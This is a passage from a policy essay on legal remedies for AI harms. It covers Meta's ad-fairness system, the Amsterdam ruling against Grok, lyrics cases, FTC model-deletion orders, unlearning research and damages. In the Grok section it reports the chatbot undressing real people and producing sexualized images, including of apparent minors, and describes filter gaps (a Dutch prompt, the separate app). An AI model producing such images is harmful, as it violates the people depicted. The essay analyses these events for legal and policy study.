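To protect privacy, Meta's tool processed views in batches and released only totals for each group. It also added random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could work out one user's estimated race by comparing two results. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's engineering paper, give the size of the noise for one common version of the technique:

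σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about ten views. Meta's published descriptions do not give its settings or batch size, but its white paper uses batches of 15 as an example. Noise of ten views would make the count from a single batch of 15 nearly useless. Over 1,000 batches, the noise adds up to about 300 views in 15,000, or 2 percent, because random errors partly cancel. The system could therefore measure ads with many views much more accurately than ads with few.

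The calculation then needs three formulas, in which an impression is one display of an ad to one person:

Eligible ratio of a group = impressions of all ads shown to eligible users in the group over 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users over 30 days

Delivery ratio of a group = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

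Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the ad's actual audience to match its eligible audience. The parties called this measure the Earth Mover's Distance, and it is different from the variance used in statistics.

Suppose the eligible audience for a flat's ad is 50 percent women. After 2,000 impressions, 62 percent have gone to women and 38 percent to men. The variance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, or 12 percent, and removing it would mean moving 240 impressions from women to men. The settlement requires less. The ad would meet the looser threshold of 10 percent if 40 impressions moved, leaving women with 60 percent, and the stricter threshold of 5 percent if 140 moved.

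Race uses the same formula with four groups: Black, Hispanic, White and other. Suppose the eligible ratios are 15, 20, 55 and 10 percent and the delivery ratios are 9, 18, 65 and 8 percent. The variance is half the sum of the differences, 6 + 2 + 10 + 2, which is 10 percent, so the ad passes the looser threshold. But Black users received 40 percent fewer impressions than their share of the eligible audience would predict. The ad can still pass because the variance is measured in percentage points of the whole audience, so a large relative loss for a small group adds only a few points.

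Finally, coverage is the share of housing ads at or below the threshold:

Coverage = housing ads with variance within the threshold ÷ all housing ads counted

### Changing the auction while the ad runs

Meta could not program its system to show a housing ad to more men, because it had decided to withhold each user's sex and race from the system to prevent bias. The engineers instead gave the system a numerical summary of each user's past activity on ads, leaving out stated sex and similar data. Meta acknowledges that users' habits still correlate somewhat with sex and race, and the system depends on that correlation to correct bias in who sees the ads.

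The engineers trained the system on simulated auctions using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. The system earned a point for each boosted ad that reached a member of an under-served group and lost a point for each that reached a member of an over-served one. Because of the privacy rules, it received only a noisy total for each batch, and a neural network used many of these totals to estimate which kinds of user had earned the points.

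When a real housing ad began to run, the system let the first batch of impressions go out unchanged and measured the variance. From then on it decided, each time the ad entered an auction, whether to multiply its bid:

Total bid = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality score

Suppose women have so far seen too much of the ad for the flat. A user arrives whose summary resembles those of past users in the under-served group. The flat ad's bid is worth 8 and its quality score is 2, for a total of 10, while a rival ad for shoes has a total of 12. A multiplier of 1.3 on the bid raises the flat ad's total to 12.4, so it wins. After each batch, the system measured the variance again and adjusted its choices.

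Meta used one fixed multiplier for every boost, large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time in historical data. It trained separate controllers for sex and race and raised the bid only when both selected a boost. The engineers also tested a version that otherwise lowered the bid. In a two-week trial on Meta's live system, this version cut the number of ads over the 10 percent threshold by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race, compared with 54 and 30 percent for the version that only raised bids. Both versions did better in simulation, which Timmaraju and colleagues attribute to delays in the live system and differences between the simulated and real auctions.

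The system needed many impressions per ad to work well. With batches of 15 impressions, it had 1,000 chances to correct itself on an ad with 15,000 impressions, but only ten on an ad with 150. That helps explain why the targets leave out ads with fewer than 300 impressions.

### The targets and the reviewer

The targets rose in three steps during 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the judge, and the December figures applied for the rest of the term. The last two columns of the table show the coverage that Guidehouse, the consulting firm serving as reviewer, verified in 2024.

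| Housing ads counted | Variance | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 | Verified, January–April 2024 | Verified, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
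| Over 1,000 impressions | Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

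Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the government's consent. The figures in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) show that Meta had met every December target by the end of August. On the 10 percent threshold for race, Meta's results of 80.1 and 81.0 percent matched the December targets to one decimal place. The parties had probably chosen targets close to what they expected the system to achieve. The results for race kept improving through 2024, even though Meta no longer had a higher target to reach.

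Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad and the overall coverage, and its numbers matched Meta's exactly. But it started from totals Meta supplied, so the match mainly shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse made up a set of users and ads and ran Meta's methods on them. At the 5 percent threshold for race, 39.2 percent of the made-up ads passed when Guidehouse measured the whole eligible audience, and 43.6 percent passed with Meta's samples. Guidehouse judged the samples large enough by usual survey standards, and the parties had agreed to sampling in advance.

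The reviewer, Guidehouse, also found faults in Meta's process. A software problem had made some samples smaller than intended, and the June 2024 report found that Meta had left out some ads that advertisers had labelled with more than one category, such as housing and credit. Meta's narrowest margin in that period was 1.3 percentage points, on race. Guidehouse recalculated with the missing ads and still found that Meta had met every target. In the next period, covered by the October 2024 report, the narrowest margin was 3.4 points, on sex.

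The consequences of missing a target would have been mild at first. After one miss, Meta would have owed an explanation and a plan to fix the problem. After two in a row, the parties could have started a dispute procedure that allowed at least sixty days of talks before the government went to the judge.

### A test from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They could not run real housing ads without the system, because Meta requires advertisers to label them as housing, and the label switches the system on. So they took ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and ran each one once with the housing label and once without it.

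They repeated this on three audiences for both sex and race, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and contained equal numbers of Black and White men and women. Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers took Black voters from some regions and White voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their region.

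The system did what the settlement required. Without the system, the variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 percent for every ad and below 5 percent for 15 of them. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent for 15 of 18 ads.

Ads with the housing label reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average than ads without it, and each thousand people reached cost 12.02 percent more. Because the budgets were equal, the two figures largely measure the same effect. One likely cause is that the system bought impressions against higher competing bids and lost some cheap ones when it lowered its own bids. Meta's white paper had said that this kind of adjustment does not necessarily change what advertisers pay.

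For the hair product ad, the researchers also counted each group separately. In four of six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad once the system was on. This is levelling down, which makes treatment equal by giving the better-served group less without giving anyone else more.

The researchers did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system. This makes the system look accurate almost by definition, though the estimates were nearly the same as the make-up of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists. More important, the cost figures of 9.82 and 12.02 percent measure the whole effect of the housing label, and the Variance Reduction System may be only part of that effect. Meta also said that it was removing sensitive inputs from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads, which could by itself make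 those ads less efficient.

### Meeting the target without the result

A housing advocate wants more people from under-served groups to learn about homes. The settlement measures something related but different, so Meta could comply in several ways without achieving that goal.

The variance measure counts impressions, not people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance is zero when the audience is evenly split between men and women. Imana and colleagues use this example to argue for counting the different people reached.

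The coverage target also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Up to 19 percent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions may miss the 10 percent threshold for race, by any margin, and Meta may choose which. In the researchers' sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of all impressions. If housing ads vary in size in a similar way, Meta could exempt a similar share of their impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, and its system works best on ads with many impressions, which makes it less likely. But the reviewer could not have ruled it out from coverage alone. Setting separate targets for ads of different sizes would close the loophole.

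The targets do not stop an ad's total impressions from falling, so levelling down can count as success. The researchers suggest requiring that an ad get at least as many impressions with the system as without it. They also tried a simpler approach, splitting a $20 budget equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in each racial group and of each sex than Meta's system did. A landlord could not do this, because the settlement forbids targeting housing ads by race or sex. Meta could do it for the landlord, but it would probably have to estimate the race of individual users, which its system is designed to avoid.

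The baseline does not correct for the advertiser's choices. If a landlord targets a mostly White area, the eligible audience is mostly White, and the system keeps the ad's audience close to that mix. Even a perfect score on every measure would not show who rented the flat. The law exists because of who gets housing, but the Justice Department could hardly have held Meta to that outcome, since most of the rental process happens elsewhere.

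Most of these faults come from what the parties chose to measure, and a better formula could fix several of them. They became visible only because the formula was public enough for outsiders to criticize.

### Employment, credit and the end of the term

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to employment and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues also tested this extension, using the hair product ad on three audiences. Without the system, 60 to 65 percent of impressions went to Black users. With the housing label, the share fell to 43 or 44 percent, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42 percent. With an employment or credit label, it was 55 to 60 percent, and the variance stayed above 10 percent. One ad is a small sample, and Meta may have had reasons for different settings.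 Still, Meta used the same approach in all three areas and came within the threshold only for housing, where it had agreed to a target and a reviewer.

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether the court's oversight ended then and whether the system still runs for housing, employment or credit ads. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the latest verification on the page is from December 2024. The order required Meta to run the system only until the settlement ended, so unless the parties extended the term, Meta could have switched the system off after that without breaching the order. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so a return to the old pattern could bring a new lawsuit.

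Anyone with an advertising account could repeat the test to find out whether the housing label still changes who sees an ad. The original 36 pairs cost at most $1,440 in ad budgets.

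## Orders to block outputs or delete models

Meta's settlement let a stated share of housing ads miss the threshold. But when courts forbid an AI system from producing certain outputs, they usually allow no failures, even though every such system sometimes fails. An order to delete a model is usually just as strict, because it applies no matter how little the unlawful data contributed to the model.

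### The Amsterdam ruling on Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available through its own app and website and inside X, Musk's social network. Around 29 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted there, and many used it to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in this period and judged 12,995 of them sexualized. According to PPC Land, the nonprofit scaled this up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in eleven days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children rests on only 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

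Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). It sued xAI and two X companies in a Dutch summary procedure, which lets a judge order provisional measures within weeks. The judge ruled for Offlimits on 26 March 2026.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) imposes two bans on xAI. First, xAI must not generate or distribute sexual images with a function that wholly or partly undresses people who live in the Netherlands, unless those people have explicitly agreed. The judge based this ban on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, because editing a photo of someone's face processes their personal data. Second, xAI must not make, offer, show or possess in the Netherlands any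 image that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. The judge based this ban on Dutch tort law, since such an image may show a child who does not exist. The two X companies must not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaching either ban, though for the American company only a breach of the undressing ban counts.

All three companies must tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. A company that fails to comply owes Offlimits €100,000 for each day or part of a day, up to €10 million, a cap reached after 100 days. The bans would continue after that, but breaking them would cost nothing more unless Offlimits persuaded a court to raise the cap.

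The companies said they had already solved the problem. Their lawyers wrote on 6 March that xAI had strengthened its filters against sexualized images of minors around 4 January and had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide by 20 January. Only paying subscribers could make images through X's @grok account, which the companies said ended anonymous use. The lawyers denied that Grok still allowed either kind of image.

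Offlimits responded by testing Grok on 9 March. It gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing, and Grok made the video without checking whether he had agreed. The companies replied that Grok had refused when they tried the same prompts, but they had used the version inside X. The measures they described covered that version and the website but apparently not the separate app. They had also told the court that nobody could guarantee 100 percent compliance, which the judge found hard to reconcile with their claim that such images were impossible to make.

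Offlimits also submitted Grok's images of a fictional girl, who it said was about 14, including one in a partly transparent top. The judge left open whether that image was illegal but thought it showed that users could push the boundaries. The companies admitted that they had not tested prompts that mention a child's age, because the law prohibits it. A company cannot lawfully generate thousands of abusive images to measure how often its safeguards fail. It could probably run forbidden prompts through its input filter with the image generator switched off, but that would not show what the generator produces from prompts that pass the filter. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorized testers check models for such failures.

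### What changed afterwards

Most of the known changes to Grok came before the ruling. Social Media Today reported that xAI revised Grok's code under threat of regional bans, and that this slowed the flow of images. Reuters found in February that Grok would still make deepfake nudes, and WIRED found the same in June (also covered in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). These findings do not establish a breach of the Dutch order, because its ban on undressing protects only people who live in the Netherlands. It is unclear whether Offlimits has collected any penalty.

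Canada's agreement with X and xAI is easier to verify than the Dutch order but has less legal force. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the companies had broken privacy law and had not responded adequately to the deepfakes. The companies agreed to submit quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that their safeguards work, until they have fully resolved the problem, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The commissioner cannot issue orders, and the companies refused to suspend the image tool when asked, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The Dutch order carries a penalty, which the Canadian agreement lacks, but it relies on the companies' own account of their compliance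 instead of outside audits.

In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making…*, 2026). Minnesota banned nudify apps and websites from 1 August, with fines of $500,000, and xAI failed to block the law (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). Two American attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

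An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not vigorously enforced its existing rules. Those rules required X to assess the risks of its services every year, yet none of its three reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

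### From "never" to a failure rate

Engineers can add safeguards at several points to comply with an order to "never generate" something. They can train the model to refuse by rewarding it when it declines forbidden requests, or leave material such as nude pictures out of its training data. An input classifier checks the request and any uploaded photo before the model starts, and an output classifier checks the finished image before the user sees it. The company can also block the feature in certain countries.

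A classifier scores how likely a request or image is to be forbidden, and the company blocks anything that scores above a cut-off it chooses. A lower cut-off stops more forbidden images but also more harmless ones, such as holiday photos or pictures for a medical leaflet. Some harmless images will score higher than some forbidden ones, so no cut-off removes both kinds of error. Users also look for weaknesses in the filters. Offlimits wrote its prompt in Dutch, and filters trained mainly on English are often less reliable in other languages.

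Compliance with the Dutch ban is especially hard to automate because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented or where they live. The same edit may be lawful if a woman makes it of herself but unlawful if her former boyfriend makes it. A company could ask users to prove that the face is theirs, perhaps with a short live video, or it could refuse all requests to undress people in images.

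Blocking by country is not enough to comply with the Dutch ban on undressing, because the block depends on where the user is and the ban depends on where the person in the picture lives. In January X said it would block images of real people in underwear or bikinis wherever such images are illegal, DW reported. A user in Belgium could still generate an undressed image of a woman in Rotterdam. Offlimits (2026) therefore says that Grok may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, since Grok does not check where victims live.

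To see what the ban requires, suppose a service receives 400,000 image requests a day, about the rate at which Grok posted images on X in its first eleven days. Suppose 4,000 of these requests ask it to undress a real person without consent, and 1 percent of those, or 40 a day, target people who live in the Netherlands. Suppose also that the input classifier misses 5 percent of forbidden requests, the model complies with 10 percent of those it receives, and the output classifier misses 5 percent of forbidden images.

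If these failures were independent, only 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 of forbidden requests, or one in 4,000, would succeed. But a request that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. The third row of the table assumes that the model and the output classifier each stop only half of what reaches them. If violations occur at random with a daily average of *m*, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

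| Safeguards | Dutch victims per day, on average | Chance of at least one that day | Expected penalty over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Almost 100% | €10 million |
| Input classifier only | 2 | 86% | €8.6 million |
| All three, with overlapping failures | 0.5 | 39% | €3.9 million |
| All three, with independent failures | 0.01 | 1% | €0.1 million |

The input classifier alone protects 38 of the 40 people but lowers the expected penalty by only 14 percent, because the order sets the penalty per day, regardless of how many people the company harms. The figures also assume that Offlimits discovers every violation. Many images would never leave the user's phone, so the real cost would be lower.

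To have a 95 percent chance of going a year without a violation, the company could let no more than about one in 285,000 forbidden requests succeed. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 850,000 tests without a failure to show this. The filter would also block harmless requests from other users. If the input classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 396,000 harmless requests it receives each day, it stops 3,960 of them, slightly more than the 3,800 forbidden ones it catches.

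The company can be certain of complying only if it removes the function. The Amsterdam judge noted that the companies would owe nothing if generating the images was impossible, as they claimed. For a company that keeps the function, the ban works partly as a price, much like Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, except that the money goes to Offlimits rather than to the people in the pictures. A penalty for each image, together with a duty to close any reported gap within a day, would give engineers a reason to make partial improvements. An explicit tolerance for some failures would fit the technology better still, but would be hard to defend to a woman shown in one of the tolerated images.

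### Song lyrics and a locked account

A ban is easier to comply with when it covers a fixed list of texts. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled on 11 November 2025 on nine German song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had obtained the lyrics from ChatGPT with simple requests, such as asking for the words of a song. The court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers and refused the company a six-month grace period. A program can compare every answer with the nine texts and block long matches, and GEMA can check the result by asking the same questions again. The program would miss translations and heavy paraphrases, but it would not have to judge whether anyone had consented.

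The Munich court also held that OpenAI's models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models output them. German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but the court decided that it did not cover this memorization. An output filter does not remove a copy inside the model, so OpenAI would have to retrain the model or otherwise remove the lyrics from it. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the images it was trained on. A filter may therefore be enough in some countries but not in others.

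In *Concord v. Anthropic*, filed in 2023, music publishers sued over lyrics in the training data and answers of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The two sides disputed training but agreed on filters. Under the agreement, which the judge approved in January 2025, Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails, apply similar ones to new models and not materially weaken them. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and say in writing how it will fix the problem, or that it will not. The agreement sets no failure rate. It also gives a testing role to the publishers, who know their own lyrics best.

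Music publishers suing Anthropic also asked the court to stop it from training on their lyrics while the case continued. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, mainly because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm, and partly because the request was vague. The lawsuit listed 500 songs, but the order would have covered the publishers' full catalogues, which kept growing and could contain hundreds of thousands of songs. Anthropic would have had to find all of those songs in its training data without a complete list.

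OpenAI could comply with the April 2026 order on an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account by locking it, without building a classifier. But the man could still try to sign up with a new email address or use another company's chatbot. OpenAI could check new accounts for the same phone number, payment card or device, but it might then lock out someone who shares a computer with him.

### Orders to delete a model

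All these orders let the company keep its model. That seems inadequate when the company did wrong in building it. For example, Vergnolle mentions a lawsuit that accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. If a court found this true, a filter on Grok's answers would not undo the training.

The FTC first ordered a company to destroy algorithms in 2019, in its case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to profile voters.

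| Case | The wrong the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy | Where the company stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect data about them and their friends | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it | It had already filed for bankruptcy |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models built with users' photos or face data | It had closed the app but still sold face recognition |
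| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data, unless parents consented, and models built with it | It was still trading, and paid $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Using face recognition in shops that wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves | Customers' images and any algorithms built with them | It was in bankruptcy, and had stopped using the system in 2020 |

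In the first three cases, the company was at fault for how it got the data, whereas Rite Aid was at fault mainly for how it used the system. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Deletion served some purpose, because many customers had been added to a database without knowing it, but the ban probably did more to protect shoppers.

Everalbum took faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and trained face-recognition models on the result. It also turned faces into embeddings, lists of numbers that a program can compare. The deletion order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data, so engineers had to trace the photos into embeddings and combined datasets, then into every model trained on those datasets. They also had to find later models whose training started from the weights of those models, the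 numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does. Engineers doing this tracing also need to check backups and copies on employees' machines.

Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and confirm this to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency relies on an oath because it is hard to prove that a file no longer exists, and a set of weights fits on a portable drive. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that training on different datasets can produce the same weights, so an inspector cannot prove from a new model's weights alone that a company left certain data out. The inspector would have to audit the training process, using logs, dataset lists and perhaps a partial rerun. A false oath is a crime, so managers have a strong reason to be careful, but an honest manager may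 still swear to an incomplete list of deleted models.

### What machine unlearning can deliver

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from the beginning. Exact methods do this reliably but restrict how engineers train. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues split the data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. To remove one record, engineers retrain only the model that used it, which with 20 equal parts takes about a twentieth of the computation of full training. But removing 100 records scattered at random would probably require retraining all or nearly all of the models. Chatbot developers normally train one large model on all their data, so they can't save computation this way.

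Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but much of the knowledge can remain in the weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the treated models kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 percent after their weights were rounded to four bits, a routine way to reduce the memory a model needs. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), retraining treated models on some of the removed facts recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy on others.

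Training a fresh model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning makes the forgetting harder to reverse, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). This might not satisfy a deletion order, because the company would still have developed the fresh model partly with the unlawful data. Leaving the data out of training also works well. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach it to them afterwards. A company that has already trained its model would have to retrain it from scratch to use this method.

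Unlearning may be enough when the order concerns what users see. For the lyrics of nine songs, it could work well alongside an output filter. It is a much weaker response to the Munich court's finding that the model contains a copy, since rounding the weights might bring the lyrics back. Deletion orders also try to take away the benefit the company got from the data, such as better face recognition in general, and unlearning cannot fully remove that benefit.

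### Proportion, supply chains and deterrence

Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that deletion can be far out of proportion to the wrong. As usually worded, deletion orders cover any model trained on unlawful data, whether or not the data contributed to the model's value or to any continuing harm. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and one pirated book supplies 100,000 of them. The book's share of the cost is 67 cents, but the developer would lose the whole model. A book's share of the tokens doesn't measure its value to the model, and a rare medical dataset might matter much more than its size suggests, but losing the whole model over one book would still be disproportionate.

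Wilf-Townsend would keep model deletion as a remedy and have judges consider how culpable the company was, how much deletion would harm each side and whether a narrower order would work. Some settlements already require less than model deletion. The one in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required Anthropic to destroy pirated books but not its models.

Christina Lee, another law professor, objects in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that many organizations may be involved in a single AI system. One company may collect the data, a second train the model, a third adapt it and a hospital use it. If a court orders the model's destruction, the hospital may lose a working tool although it did nothing wrong, while the company that collected the data has already been paid. An order may also fail to reach every copy. Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete its images and anything they had built from them,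 but that works only if the company knows who has them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, after researchers had found links to child abuse images in the dataset behind it, but other people had already copied the model.

Supporters reply that deletion orders deter violations. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021) that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from the algorithms they build with it. The argument is strongest where fines are small or unavailable. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and Everalbum paid nothing. A large company can budget for a fine, but losing a model can delay its products by months,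 which matters more in a fast-moving market.

None of the four companies in the table was a leading AI developer, and three had already gone bankrupt or given up the product. The orders therefore provide little evidence of whether the threat of deletion would deter a company whose whole business depends on one model. Such a company would also fight much harder in court, and a judge who thought deletion excessive might order nothing. A more credible order might require the developer to leave the data out of its next model and retire the old one by a fixed date. Developers replace their models often, so this would cost far less than immediate destruction. The order would also have to keep the old model's answers out of the new model's training data, since developers often train new models on them.

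### Did companies start keeping records?

A company that knows which data went into which model can obey a deletion order by destroying only the affected models. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, appears to have known this for at least one model. When the FTC announced the settlement, the company said that a face-recognition model it had released in September 2020 used no data from its photo app, which it could say truthfully only if it knew what data had gone into the model. But it had released the model before the settlement, so an investigation or bad publicity may have been enough to make it keep track of its data.

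There is little sign of a wider effect. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023), published four years after the Cambridge Analytica order, audited more than 1,800 text datasets for training AI. On popular hosting sites, over 70 percent of the datasets lacked licence information, and more than half of the licence labels were wrong. Companies may keep better private records, but outsiders cannot check. Legislation has since done more to make developers describe their data. The EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and a California law has required similar disclosures since January 2026. xAI sued to block the California law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

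Deletion orders may discourage record-keeping. Good records help a company limit the damage once it faces an order, but before that, a regulator or claimant can use them as evidence to get one. A company that never recorded where its photos came from can say, perhaps truthfully, that it does not know which models used them. Regulators could reverse this incentive by presuming that every model from the relevant period used the unlawful data unless the company's records show otherwise.

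## Damages and the price of harm

A court can order a company to delete a model or filter its answers, but an award of damages only requires the company to pay. The company may then go on selling the same product, so an award improves the engineering only if someone inside the company compares the cost of future claims with the cost of preventing them.

### What an injury costs the company

Suppose a product causes 20 serious injuries a year, each doing $5 million of harm, and a safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve them. A company that pays for every injury owes $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. Adding the safeguard therefore saves the company $20 million a year, and it can work this out without a judge who understands the product.

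Few companies pay for every injury, because many victims never sue and others lose. What a company expects to pay is:

Expected liability = injuries × chance that an injury leads to payment × average payment

If every victim files a claim and one claim in ten succeeds, expected liability is $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The safeguard then costs six times what it saves in liability. It would pay for itself only if at least 60 percent of injuries led to payment. A court could restore the incentive by making each award ten times larger. Punitive damages, which American juries can add to punish especially bad conduct, sometimes have a similar effect, though juries rarely calculate them this way.

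Delay also weakens the incentive. A company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money values a $5 million payment due in six years at 5 ÷ 1.1⁶, or about $2.8 million. The safeguard then saves $28 million, which is less than it costs, even if every claim succeeds. Interest from the date of the injury would correct this, but not every court awards it.

A company with $20 million in assets gains nothing from the safeguard. The company owes $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, and loses $20 million either way. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Only a safeguard that cut injuries below four a year would reduce its damages to less than its assets.

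A company can also exclude the people most likely to get hurt. Suppose 16 of the 20 injured people are under 18, and users under 18 bring in $10 million a year in profit. The table shows what each choice costs the company per year.

| | Do nothing | Add the safeguard | Close the product to under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for every injury at once | $100m | $80m | $30m |
| Company pays for every injury after six years | $56m | $58m | $21m |
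| Company pays for one injury in ten | $10m | $35m | $12m |
| Company owes for every injury but has only $20m | $20m | $20m | $20m |

Under full liability, the company does better to add the safeguard than to do nothing, but here it does better still to close the product to teenagers. It counts only the profit it loses, not what the product was worth to the teenagers who used it safely.

### Negligence, strict liability and the alternative design

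In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. By that test, a company that leaves out a $30 million safeguard against $50 million of harm is negligent. If it installs the safeguard, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the ten injuries that still happen.

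Pure strict liability makes the company pay for those ten injuries as well, however careful it was. The company therefore has a reason to look for a second safeguard that no court has considered. But judges and juries have less reason to discuss which precautions were sensible, since the answer does not affect the result.

American product law mixes strict liability with negligence. It applies strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a cracked brake line in one car out of thousands. For design defects, the Third Restatement of Torts moved the law closer to negligence in 1998, according to the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. The Restatement is guidance for judges, and many states follow it. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Florida's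 Supreme Court declined to require proof of an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept a test based on what ordinary consumers expect, although claimants there can still offer an alternative as evidence.

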